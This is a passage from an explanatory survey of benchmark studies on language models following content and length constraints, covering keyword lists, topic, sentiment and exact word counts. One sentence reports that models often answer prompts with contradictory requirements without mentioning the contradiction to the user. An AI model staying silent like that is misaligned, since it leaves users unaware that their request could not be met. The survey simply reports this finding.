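and the measured rate was 0.484. Its low joint score therefore follows from weak topic control alone, with no sign that the two requests interfered. Prior CTG still came out ahead on the combined task, but by less than six points.

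The prompted models usually included some of the required keywords but rarely all of them. LLaMA2 used at least one of the four in 89.8 percent of its zero-shot texts, but its keyword coverage was about 58 percent, far below ChatGPT's in 2023. The task was harder than Sun and colleagues' version because a text had to include words such as "meteor" and "astronaut" after an opening that wasn't chosen to suit them. CBART never missed a keyword, but its texts were less fluent, scoring 9.7 against LLaMA2's 13.2 on a measure that adjusts for word rarity.

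### The same model on an easier topic test

LLaMA2's topic score depends as much on the test as on the model. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the same LLaMA2 70B Chat wrote on the requested topic 90.6 percent of the time. The paper's benchmark, CoDI-Eval, covers sentiment, topic, keywords, length and the avoidance of toxic language, as well as sentiment and topic combined.

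Earlier tests had mostly inserted the constraint into a fixed template. Chen and colleagues wanted wording as varied as real users', so they wrote 20 instructions for each task by hand and had GPT-3.5 add to them and then rephrase them repeatedly. This gave 1,000 instructions for each task below. The scores are zero-shot success rates in percent.

| Model | Topic | Sentiment | Both at once | Keywords | Length |
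|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 70.2 | 86.2 | 73.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.1 | 88.0 | 76.1 | 80.1 | 55.0 |
| LLaMA2 70B Chat | 90.6 | 82.5 | 64.7 | 67.2 | 49.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B Chat | 90.0 | 78.8 | 64.4 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| Alpaca 7B | 92.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 44.1 | 38.5 |

Several differences between the tests could account for LLaMA2's 35-point gap on topic. CoDI-Eval lets the model write anything that fits the topic, while the re-test required it to continue an opening that might already be about something else. CoDI-Eval's classifier also scores each of 18 topics separately and accepts any text that scores above 0.5 on the requested topic, so one text can count under several topics. The re-test's classifier assigned each text to exactly one of four news categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology.

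Systems built around these categories have an advantage. All three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, which uses the same four categories, and Prior CTG and GeDi have a control for each. LLaMA2 had only a prompt that named the topic, such as "World", without explaining that this meant international news. Its weakest results were on world and business.

Chen and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-3.5's responses by hand and agreed with CoDI-Eval's topic classifier on 98.5 percent of them, so its generous rule does not seem to pass many texts that people would reject. These models could apparently write about a subject easily in their own way, but they had difficulty turning an arbitrary opening into a particular category of news.

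The re-test also contradicts the 2023 comparison less than it first appears to. In both studies, the openly available large models trailed the best specialised system on topic, while the best of them came close to it or beat it on sentiment. Only ChatGPT beat the specialised system on topic in 2023, and the re-test did not include ChatGPT.

CoDI-Eval also supports the broader 2023 spectrum. It reports a success rate for each task instead of a comparison with rival systems, and every model in the table again scores much higher on topic and sentiment than on length. The length score combines easy and hard requests. GPT-3.5 met 98 percent of requests for a minimum word count, 76 percent for a maximum, 58 percent for a range, 37 percent for an approximate count and 6 percent for an exact one. GPT-3.5 therefore struggled more with narrow targets than with length in general.

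### Why worked examples helped in one study and hurt in another

Worked examples raised every large model's sentiment and topic scores in 2023, but in the re-test they lowered both scores for both prompted models. On sentiment, LLaMA2 lost 8.6 points and Falcon lost 14.

The examples are the most likely reason. Lorandi and Belz used the same two texts for every request of a given kind, and reused them for sentiment, topic and keywords by changing only the label. For most openings, the "positive" example was a sentence about the moon's interior cooling, and the "negative" one compared a test article to "the sail the company plans to fly in 2016". Both are neutral, so a model that imitated them would write neutral text. The same two sentences illustrated the topics of science and business, and sports and world had no example.

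Prompt formatting may also have hurt LLaMA2's keyword control, which collapsed on the story and caption openings once examples were added. Those openings used the story prompt templates, which contain errors as printed.

Chen and colleagues tested directly whether matching the examples to the request matters, but only for exact lengths and on only 100 instructions. GPT-3.5 met 8 percent of the requests without examples. Randomly chosen examples lowered that rate by 4 points, while examples at or near the requested length raised it by 7. Across all of CoDI-Eval, when models were given five examples that were not matched to the request, the change in their average scores ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 4. The two studies of sentiment and topic can therefore both be right, because examples help when they show the requested property and can hurt when they show something else.

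### Newer models and sentiment on a numerical scale

The prompted models in these tests date from 2023. More recent experiments mostly specify how positive a text should be, rather than just asking for a positive one. This is a much tighter constraint, since far fewer ordinary answers would score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1 than would count as positive.

Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026), in *SENSESHIFT*, used such a scale. They picked one sentence from a story or review and asked for a replacement with a given sentiment score. The prompted models included GPT-4o-mini and two open models from 2025, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. Their own system has 395 million parameters. It reads the text on both sides of the gap and a token that gives the target score to the nearest 0.1, then fills in the new sentence one token at a time.

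On stories, GPT-OSS-120B missed the target sentiment by 0.30 on average and the small system by 0.20. When Masoudian and colleagues reduced the scale to negative, neutral and positive, GPT-OSS-120B was right 66 percent of the time, Qwen3-32B 65 percent, GPT-4o-mini 54 percent and the small system 78 percent. The correlation between requested and measured sentiment was 0.79 for both GPT-OSS-120B and the small system. GPT-OSS-120B therefore raised and lowered sentiment as consistently as the small system did, but its sentences were further from the requested values on average.

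The scoring helps explain this. VADER, a fast rule-based sentiment scorer, labelled the small system's training data and also scored every output. The small system was therefore trained on the same scale used to test it, while the prompt for the large models specified only that −1 was the most negative value and 1 the most positive. A version of the small system trained on reviews got 61 percent right on stories, below GPT-OSS-120B. But the version trained on stories got 85 percent right on reviews, so its advantage is not limited to the type of text it was trained on. People compared its sentences only with those of a fine-tuned model of 2 billion parameters, not with those of the large models.

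Asking for a degree of sentiment in words is not reliable either. Masoudian and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for positive, neutral or negative story endings, with and without "very". Adding the word made little difference to the endings' VADER sentiment scores, which leaned positive and seldom reached either extreme.

Sun and colleagues also asked for degrees of sentiment, in the form of star ratings, and ChatGPT's text usually matched the rating requested. Language models probably handle stars better than decimals because reviews on the web often come with star ratings. None of these experiments includes a frontier model of 2026, and Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might narrow the gap they found.

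### Order, level and side effects

A model can put several texts in the right order of intensity without giving any of them the requested intensity. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, measured the order. They asked three models of 11 to 14 billion parameters for texts at five levels of humour, persuasiveness, clarity, politeness, assertiveness or formality. GPT-4.1 compared the five texts in pairs, which produced a ranking. If dᵢ is the difference between a text's requested rank and its judged rank, and there are no ties, the rank correlation for five texts is

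ρ = 1 − (d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²) / 20

A perfect order scores 1, and an order with two neighbours swapped scores 0.9. For most single attributes, Gemma 3-12B and Qwen3-14B averaged around 0.9 or higher. Clarity was the main exception, with Gemma scoring 0.15 when it turned structured data into text.

Control often weakened when the prompt also set a level for another attribute. When the prompt added a random level of persuasiveness, the correlation for humour in text written from structured data fell from 0.73 to 0.17 for Llama 3.2-11B, but only from 0.90 to 0.81 for Qwen3-14B. In the re-test, by contrast, LLaMA2 controlled sentiment equally well with or without a topic. A model may have enough freedom to satisfy two coarse requests, but it has much less when it must match two requested levels.

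To measure the level itself, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a scale in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*. GPT-4 compared texts in pairs, and the Elo rating system from chess turned the results into ratings. On the anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" is near the bottom and "I won't tolerate this madness!" is near the top. The ten requested degrees correspond to evenly spaced ratings, and the error is the difference between the requested and achieved ratings. Larger models were sometimes worse at matching the requested rating. Prompting worked about as well as altering the model's internal activations, or better. Altering activations also failed in most of Masoudian and colleagues' tests.

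For reading level, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts to be, for example, "slightly" or "much" harder to read. Formulas measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This let Chang and colleagues separate two kinds of error:

miscalibration = distance missed in the requested direction / distance requested

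side effects = distance moved in other directions / total distance moved

Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same, but difficulty rises by 0.3 and formality by 0.4. Miscalibration is then 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The text has moved a distance of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the side effects are 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Larger models were better calibrated but had almost as many side effects. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The lowest median for side effects in a single attempt was still 0.718, from Llama 3.3 70B. When asked only for harder text, this model also made it more formal. It did worse on requests that went against this tendency, such as for harder but less formal text, than on requests to increase both difficulty and formality. More detailed prompts improved the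 smaller model's calibration but did not solve the side effects.

The smaller model could write texts closer to the request, but rarely did so on its first attempt. When Chang and colleagues generated four rewrites with it and kept the best, its median overall error was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 from one attempt. Each further doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031.

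Training worked better in a simpler test with only reading difficulty and formality. Reinforcement learning cut the same model's average error from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 when choosing the best of 128 attempts. Almost all of the gain came from calibration, and average side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model's 0.147 is misleadingly low, however, because in 13 percent of cases the model copied the source text unchanged, which causes no side effects but ignores the request.

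## Keyword inclusion as the list grows

A keyword constraint can contain any number of words, whereas a sentiment or topic constraint is a single request. Language models usually include most of the words on a list, but they become more likely to miss at least one as the list grows. One omission is enough to fail the constraint, as when a recipe leaves out one of ten required ingredients.

### From one word to ten

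Suppose that each required word appears in a model's output with probability c, and that the appearance of one word has no effect on the others. For a list of k words, the share of outputs that contain them all is

S = cᵏ

With keyword coverage of c = 0.95 and a list of ten words, the share of outputs that include every word is S = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so about two outputs in five lack at least one word. The table gives S in percent for other lists.

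| Words on the list | Coverage 90% | Coverage 95% | Coverage 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73 | 86 | 97 |
| 5 | 59 | 77 | 95 |
| 10 | 35 | 60 | 90 |
| 15 | 21 | 46 | 86 |
| 20 | 12 | 36 | 82 |

Treating the words as independent is only an approximation. The share of outputs that include every word depends on how the missing words are spread across outputs, as it did with the 2023 keyword scores. For ten words at 95 percent coverage, that share could be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent.

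In *GPT's Devastated and LLaMA's Content*, Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025) studied a task on which one model fits the formula and another does not. Each prompt asked for a sentence and contained three common words, such as "finals", "semester" and "math", and one of 18 emotions. One intended use was communication aids for people with limited motor control, who could enter a few words and have a model write the sentence. GPT-4 included all three words in 93.6 percent of its sentences, and the formula predicts 93.5 percent from its coverage of 97.8 percent.

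LLaMA-3's coverage was 86.2 percent, so the formula predicts that 64 percent of its sentences would contain all three words, but 78.1 percent did. The difference arises because 9.2 percent of its sentences contained none of the words. Without those sentences, coverage was 94.9 percent and the formula predicts 85.6 percent, close to the actual 86.0 percent, so the independence assumption fits well here.

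The 93.6 percent figure measures only keyword inclusion. Participants separately rated how well the sentences conveyed the emotion, and most average ratings were fairly high. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that asking for an emotion does little harm to keyword use, but they don't report a keyword rate for the same prompts without an emotion.

### Longer lists and three weaknesses

*Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly success falls as the list grows. Models had to write a sentence using a given set of words from CommonGen, a benchmark Sun and colleagues also used, and succeeded only if every word appeared. On CommonGen's own short lists, GPT-4 succeeded 95 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 91 percent, LLaMA3-8B 63 percent and LLaMA2-13B 55 percent, while LLaMA2-7B had the lowest success rate.

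The longer lists contained words drawn at random from the whole benchmark. GPT-3.5's success rate fell from 98 percent with three words to 13 percent with 15, and GPT-4's declined more slowly. Having more words to include explains only a small part of GPT-3.5's fall. If each word is included independently, a rate of 98 percent on three words implies that each appears about 99.3 percent of the time, and at that level all 15 would appear in 90 percent of sentences. A rate of 13 percent implies only about 87 percent per word. Each word therefore became harder to include, perhaps because 15 random words rarely belong in one sentence.

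Li and colleagues also tried three practical tasks. The two shown below are writing recipes from a list of ingredients and summarizing biographical tables from Wikipedia. The figures are the percentages of texts that included every keyword, and "split" is a method Li and colleagues devised.

| Model | Recipe, 5 words | Recipe, 10 | Recipe, 15 | Table, 5 words | Table, 10 | Table, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
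| LLaMA2-7B | 90 | 21 | 5 | 87 | 21 | 21 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 89 | 27 | 17 | 84 | 45 | 39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90 | 42 | 54 | 97 | 80 | 77 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 80 | 45 | 100 | 87 | 91 |
| LLaMA2-7B, split | 98 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| LLaMA2-13B, split | 100 | 96 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5, split | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With 15 keywords, GPT-4 succeeded on 91 percent of the summaries but only 45 percent of the recipes, so the length of the list alone does not predict success well. The summary keywords all came from a table about one person, while the ingredients came from a food database and did not necessarily suggest a single dish. Li and colleagues noticed that recipes usually opened with a sentence introducing the dish. When the list was long, that sentence tended to mention only a few ingredients, and the rest of the recipe left out the others.

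Li and colleagues identified three more specific weaknesses, one of which was position bias. When they shuffled each of 100 lists 20 times, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-13B favoured words near the start, while LLaMA2-7B favoured words near the end. Their results for LLaMA3-8B are unclear because the text describes a preference for late words, but the plotted data show a preference for early words.

Compound words also caused trouble. GPT-4 split 42 percent of them into parts, and its coverage was 58 percent for compounds, compared with 92 percent for other words. Given "courthouse", one model wrote about a basketball court built beside a house. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is how models divide words into tokens, but they did not test this.

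The third weakness was that changing the decoding settings barely helped. With ten keywords, adjusting the temperature or limiting the choice to the most probable tokens changed coverage by no more than about 4 points. These settings affect how random each token choice is, but they don't depend on which keywords are still missing.

### Splitting the list

The method that Li and colleagues call Divide and Conquer Generation supplies that information. It works as follows:

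1. The model writes a text from the full list.
2. A program finds the required words in the text and removes them from the list.
3. The model writes another text using only the missing words.
4. The procedure merges the new text with the earlier one and checks the list again.
5. The cycle repeats until no words are missing or it reaches a set limit.

On random lists of 15 words, this raised LLaMA2-7B's success rate from about 4 percent to 97 percent with a limit of four rounds. A simple model shows why the gain is so large. If each missing word has probability q of appearing in any round, the chance of having all 15 after n rounds is

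S = (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)¹⁵

With q = 0.8, S is 3.5 percent after one round and 97.6 percent after four, close to both measured rates. The model doesn't have to include all the words at once, because each round keeps the progress from earlier rounds. Rejection sampling loses that progress because it discards any sentence that is missing a word and starts again. Li and colleagues report that splitting outperforms rejection sampling by more than 40 percent.

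Five volunteers found little sign that merging made the text disjointed. They rated 20 texts from each method for coherence, and the average was 4.88 out of 5 for texts produced by splitting and 4.94 for those produced the ordinary way. But GPT-4o wrote these texts, and a strong model probably leaves fewer words to merge. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about LLaMA2-7B, for which splitting made the largest difference. The extra rounds also take more computation.

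### Lists of hundreds of words

Li and colleagues' scores are now mainly of historical interest. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, which tests whether a model can write a business report that includes up to 500 required words. The best of 20 models included 68 percent of the words when all 500 were required. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises three ways that coverage declined as the list grew. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain list length and then fell quickly, GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its coverage early.

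A model may also respond to a long list by pasting the words in without writing a proper report. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored nearly 6,000 of the IFScale reports after dropping 52 that did this. With 500 words on the list, the share included in the re-scored reports ranged from about 7 to 69 percent across 24 model configurations.

The newest scores come from *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a May 2026 re-run of IFScale by Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems. The newer models included every word on lists of 500, so Arize switched to a vocabulary of 10,000. GPT-5.5 kept 99 percent coverage up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half the words at 2,000, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000. Other failures occurred because Claude's safety filter blocked lists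 with certain word combinations, and because Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output limit on reasoning before it wrote a report.

Even 99 percent coverage of 5,000 words leaves about 50 missing, so almost none of those reports would pass if every word had to appear. The result at 500 words is much stronger, because 100 percent coverage means that every report included all the words. Arize does not publish quality scores for the reports, and a coherent document rarely needs thousands of arbitrary words. But the collapse at 15 words that Li and colleagues saw in GPT-3.5 was clearly a limit of that generation of models.

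### Position, order and exclusion

A keyword can be harder to control if the prompt also specifies where it must go. *LexInstructEval* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 2,475 instructions built from rules about words, letters and punctuation. For example, a rule can require that a particular sentence in a particular paragraph contain a given word, or that it not start with that word. The best model, o3, followed 70.2 percent of the instructions, while GPT-4o followed 27.8 percent. Nesting, such as specifying a word within a sentence within a paragraph, usually reduced accuracy more than adding another simple rule did.

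Ren and colleagues' results for reasoning models are mixed, although they say these models consistently did better. OpenAI's reasoning models were far ahead, but several small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored below ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) allows a more direct comparison. Fifteen models wrote short texts under one to 12 constraints that a program could check. When given only one constraint, the models included required words 98 percent of the time and followed a rule about how sentences begin 93 percent of the time. Averaged over all the prompts, success fell only to 80 percent for required words but to 48 percent for sentence beginnings. Success with acrostics, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, fell from 99 to 50 percent.

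A word is harder to exclude when it was likely to appear. *Don't Say It!* (2026) used the game Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using the most obvious related ones. Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words in 34.0 percent of its descriptions when the prompt did not mention them, and in 91.2 percent when it did. The rate without a mention is much higher for less obvious words, since most answers omit a random word anyway. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o avoided forbidden keywords 95 percent of the time and included required ones 98 percent of the time.

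The order of items in the prompt has no consistent effect. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 20 constraints for texts such as marketing emails. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on later ones. Kutomanov reports that errors on IFScale were spread evenly over short lists, became more common towards the end of lists of 150 to 200 words, and evened out again on the longest lists. Vasileva found almost no effect of position with up to 12 constraints. Moving an important keyword to the front may therefore help one model and hurt another.

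### How constraints interfere

Keywords can also make other constraints harder to meet. For nearly all the models Purpura and colleagues tested, responses that used the required keywords were more likely to miss a readability target. The correlation between meeting the two constraints was −0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.32 for Mixtral. Longer words lower the readability score, so a list of business terms can push a text out of the target range. The true conflict may be larger, because the checker passed any response that scored at least half marks on a constraint, so a response could pass with several keywords missing.

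Vasileva tested 601 pairs of constraints for conflicts and found that failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. Most of the larger correlations came from constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, a text with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on that number. Vasileva concludes that success collapses because failures accumulate, not because particular pairs of constraints clash.

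Constraints may still interfere with one another in a more general way. The correlations measure whether two constraints fail in the same text, but they would miss an effect in which each new constraint makes all the others slightly harder to satisfy. Vasileva's results suggest such an effect, since the average success rate per constraint fell from about 72 percent with one constraint to 41 percent with eight. Kutomanov found a similar effect with rules that cannot conflict in meaning. Each rule required GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, and the model's accuracy fell below 95 percent after about 37 rules.

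*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) attributes much of the decline to growing tension between instructions. Both explanations are plausible. Arbitrary rules mainly add to the load, while a realistic brief may also contain requirements that are in tension, such as technical vocabulary, simple language and brevity.

When requirements contradict each other, models often don't tell the user. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o answered 97.5 percent of prompts with one or two contradictions without mentioning them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed them out in 45 percent of cases, although it detected contradictions well when asked to look for them. A missing keyword may therefore be the only sign that the request was impossible.

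### When a keyword list becomes a hard constraint

Requiring one or two words from the subject of a request is a coarse constraint, but it tightens quickly as the list grows. If each word would appear in half of all ordinary answers, independently of the others, ten words would appear together in only about one answer in 1,000, so a list of common words can still be a hard constraint. A single word can also be a hard constraint if it must appear in a fixed position, or if it is the obvious word to use and is forbidden.

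Models can meet some hard constraints. The best models of 2026 include all 500 words from an arbitrary list, though almost no ordinary report would contain them all. Keyword lists are unusually easy to satisfy because a missing word can be added almost anywhere. That is why splitting the list works so well, and why the small fine-tuned CBART could include every keyword in Lorandi and Belz's test. This advantage disappears when the text has little room for changes. Fifteen required words fit easily into a 300-word report, but a sentence of exactly 20 words has room for only five others to connect them.

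## Exact word counts compared with ranges

The same task can be given with an exact length, such as "exactly ten words", or a looser one, such as "between 8 and 12 words" or "at most 500 words". This makes length a good constraint for measuring how much harder precision makes a task. Zhan and colleagues compared exact counts with a range on very short answers. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared exact lengths with upper and lower limits on texts of up to 8,192 words. In both studies, models did far better with the looser requests, because the permitted lengths covered their small counting errors or the length they would have written anyway.

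### The same short tasks with an exact count and a range

Zhan and colleagues built a test suite called WISE from 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet in the solar system. Each request had a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Thirteen models answered every request three times, with a limit of 120 tokens per answer. The checker split each response at spaces and counted the pieces, so "sixty-four" was one word and any introductory phrase counted towards the total.

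When instructed to "Answer using exactly N words", Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the correct number of words 82.3 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, did so 62.7 percent of the time. Five other models scored between 53 and 59 percent, and four scored between 24 and 37 percent. The average for all eleven was the 49.5 percent mentioned earlier.

The other two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored below 10 percent, and Zhan and colleagues left them out of the main averages. The models' saved answers averaged about three words whether the target was 5 or 12. The token limit doesn't explain this, since the answers were far shorter than it allowed. The researchers had not kept the raw responses, so they could not rule out a fault in how their software extracted the text. This makes the scores poor evidence of how well Gemini models count.

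Six of the eleven models also answered the same 100 requests when asked for 8 to 12 words, and again when told to use a given keyword exactly once. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Exactly N words | 8 to 12 words | Keyword exactly once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3 | 100.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.3 | 97.0 | 91.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.7 | 73.7 | 78.7 |
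| GPT-4o mini | 53.7 | 97.0 | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 36.3 | 92.0 | 73.7 |
| Mistral Small | 24.7 | 76.7 | 62.3 |
| Average | 47.2 | 89.4 | 77.4 |

The average success rate was 42 points higher for the range than for the exact count. The comparison is imperfect because a quarter of the exact targets were five words, which is outside the range. Zhan and colleagues also don't report how many answers would have had 8 to 12 words without any length instruction.

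Even so, the size of the errors accounts for most of the gap. Across the eleven models, answers to the exact instruction were off by 0.71 words on average, counting the correct answers as zero. Since 50.5 percent of answers missed, the average miss was

0.71 / 0.505 ≈ 1.4 words

A model that aims for 10 words and misses by one or two still meets a range of 8 to 12 words. It can therefore do well on the range without counting any better than it does on the exact target.

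The two tests also rank models differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat DeepSeek Chat by 18 points on exact counts but trailed it by 18 points on the range. DeepSeek Chat's exact score varied across three runs with the same instruction, at 36.3, 34.0 and 49.3 percent. In the third run, Haiku also scored 49.3 percent, so two models with the same exact score can differ greatly in how far their misses are from the target. Exact scores are therefore of little use to someone who only needs a caption of roughly ten words.

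### Ten ways to ask for the same count

Zhan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the wording of a constraint changes the score. They wrote ten instructions that all require exactly N words and gave them to the same models with the same tasks and checker. The table gives average success rates for the eleven models.

| Instruction | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1 |
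| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 36.9 |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | 34.0 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | 25.2 |
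| Use no word count except N | 18.7 |

The results came from two runs. The plain instruction scored 49.5 percent in one and 49.2 in the other, so random variation in the average is small compared with most of these differences.

Negative wording cannot be the whole explanation, because "Do not fail to" did not lower scores. Scores also fell 18 points when a positive instruction had its number moved to the end of the sentence, and 6.7 points with another positive version, "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words". Zhan and colleagues conclude that several features act together, including the length of the instruction, the position of the number and the use of negation.

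In Zhan and colleagues' results, every instruction with the phrase "exactly N words" scored higher than every instruction without it, both in the table and in the separate test of positive wordings. Users probably write this phrase more often than the alternatives, so models may have been trained on it more. The experiments did not vary the phrase on its own, so this explanation remains untested.

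The wording also changed the kind of mistake. Asked for the largest planet in five words, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet." When told to avoid any number of words other than five, it added a sixth word and wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet here." DeepSeek Chat answered another negative version with just "Jupiter". Under "Use no word count except N", 9.3 percent of answers had at most two words, compared with 0.5 percent under the plain instruction.

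Some models were much more sensitive to the instruction's wording than others. "Avoid using any number of words other than N" cut Haiku's success rate from 54.7 to 4.7 percent but lowered Claude Opus 4.8's by only about three points. But "Use no word count except N" cut Opus's from 80.7 to 24.0 percent and moved it from first place to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini. Of the pairs of models that were not tied, 24.1 percent changed order under this instruction. A ranking based on one template can therefore partly reflect how well each model follows that template.

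People understood the awkward versions. Five annotators judged whether six of the instructions required exactly N words, and they agreed at least 90 percent of the time on each. They were unanimous about both the plain instruction and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", but the models scored 12.2 points lower on the second.

Wording affected success less with the range than with exact counts. For the six models tested on both, an "avoid" version of the instruction lowered average success from 47.2 to 22.6 percent on exact counts, but only from 89.4 to 80.6 percent on the range. A range therefore allows for some of the error that an awkward prompt introduces, as well as ordinary miscounting.

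Newer models still sometimes fail one version of a simple request and pass others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on groups of four prompts that differed only in details such as names or the order of clauses. The tasks were easy for people and included following strict formatting rules, although most of the models' errors involved images. GPT-6.2 Astra was right in 97.8 percent of single attempts, but its estimated chance of answering all four prompts correctly four times each was 92.4 percent. For Claude Fable 5.2, the figures were 93.4 and 73.7 percent.

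Among the twelve best models, most groups with any failures had them on only one of the four prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's figure for all 16 attempts was 98.3 percent on text-based rules and arithmetic, which come closest to word counting. These results suggest that the best models have become more consistent, but they don't show how well the models count words, because Kelly and colleagues do not score length constraints separately.

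### Using a keyword once and writing strict JSON

Using a keyword exactly once is also a counting constraint, but it is much easier to meet than an exact length. The keyword never appeared in the request, so a model had to add it to the answer. The average success rate fell from 77.4 percent to 44.3 percent when the instruction used "avoid" wording, and to 55.3 percent when it used a direct prohibition.

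Most of the additional failures were omissions. Across seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 22.8 percent under the positive wording to 58.9 percent under the "avoid" wording, while repeated use of the keyword became rarer. The models may have treated a warning about how often to use the word as a warning against using it at all. GPT-4o mini's success rate fell from 70.3 to 9.3 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose slightly, from 88.0 to 91.0 percent.

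Zhan and colleagues also tested a constraint that involves no counting. Six models had to answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data, with exactly the requested fields and no other text. The "avoid" version did best, at 20.6 percent, against 13.1 percent for the positive version. Zhan and colleagues take this as evidence that whether a given wording helps or hurts depends on the constraint.

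That evidence is weak because the improvement comes from a single model. GPT-4o mini rose from 7.0 to 55.0 percent, while the average of the other five models fell from 14.3 to 13.7 percent. The scores were low in large part because the checker was strict. Models often wrapped usable JSON in the formatting marks that chat programs use to display code, and the checker then rejected the whole response. Both Claude models scored zero under every wording.

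### A graded score for longer texts

WISE stops at 12 words, while Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, LIFEBench, covers ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words, each double the one before. It has 360 tasks: 120 open questions, 120 creative writing prompts, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long documents to summarize. Half are in English and half in Chinese, where the benchmark counts characters instead of words. LIFEBench combines each task with every length and three kinds of requirement ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), which makes 10,800 prompts.

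Exact match would be close to zero for texts of thousands of words, so Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit. If N is the requested length and L the length of the text, the relative error is

d = (L − N) / N

For "equal to", the score is

100 · e^(5d) if the text is too short (d < 0)

100 · e^(−2d) if it is long enough (d ≥ 0)

With a target of 1,000 words, a text of 800 words has d = −0.2 and scores 100 · e^(−1) ≈ 37. A text of 1,200 words has d = 0.2 and scores 100 · e^(−0.4) ≈ 67. Zhang and colleagues penalize short texts more heavily because a user can cut extra words but has to write missing ones. Penalizing long texts more heavily would make sense for a form that rejects anything over its limit.

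For "at most", a text scores 100 if it is within the limit and loses points at the same rate as before if it is longer. For "at least", a text scores 100 if it reaches the minimum and loses points if it is shorter. The table gives averages over all ten lengths for some of the 26 models.

| Model | Equal to | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
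| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.9 | 90.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 48.7 | 99.9 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

Only the first three models in the table reached 60 on "equal to", whereas 19 of the 26 scored above 90 on "at most".

These scores give partial credit for near misses, so they are not success rates. With a target of 16 words, a text that is one word short scores 73 and a text that is one word over scores 88. GPT-4o mini's average of 75 at this length could therefore come from a model that never hit the target. o3-mini averaged 96.7, and because every miss lowers the score by at least 11.7 points, it must have written exactly the requested length at least 71 percent of the time.

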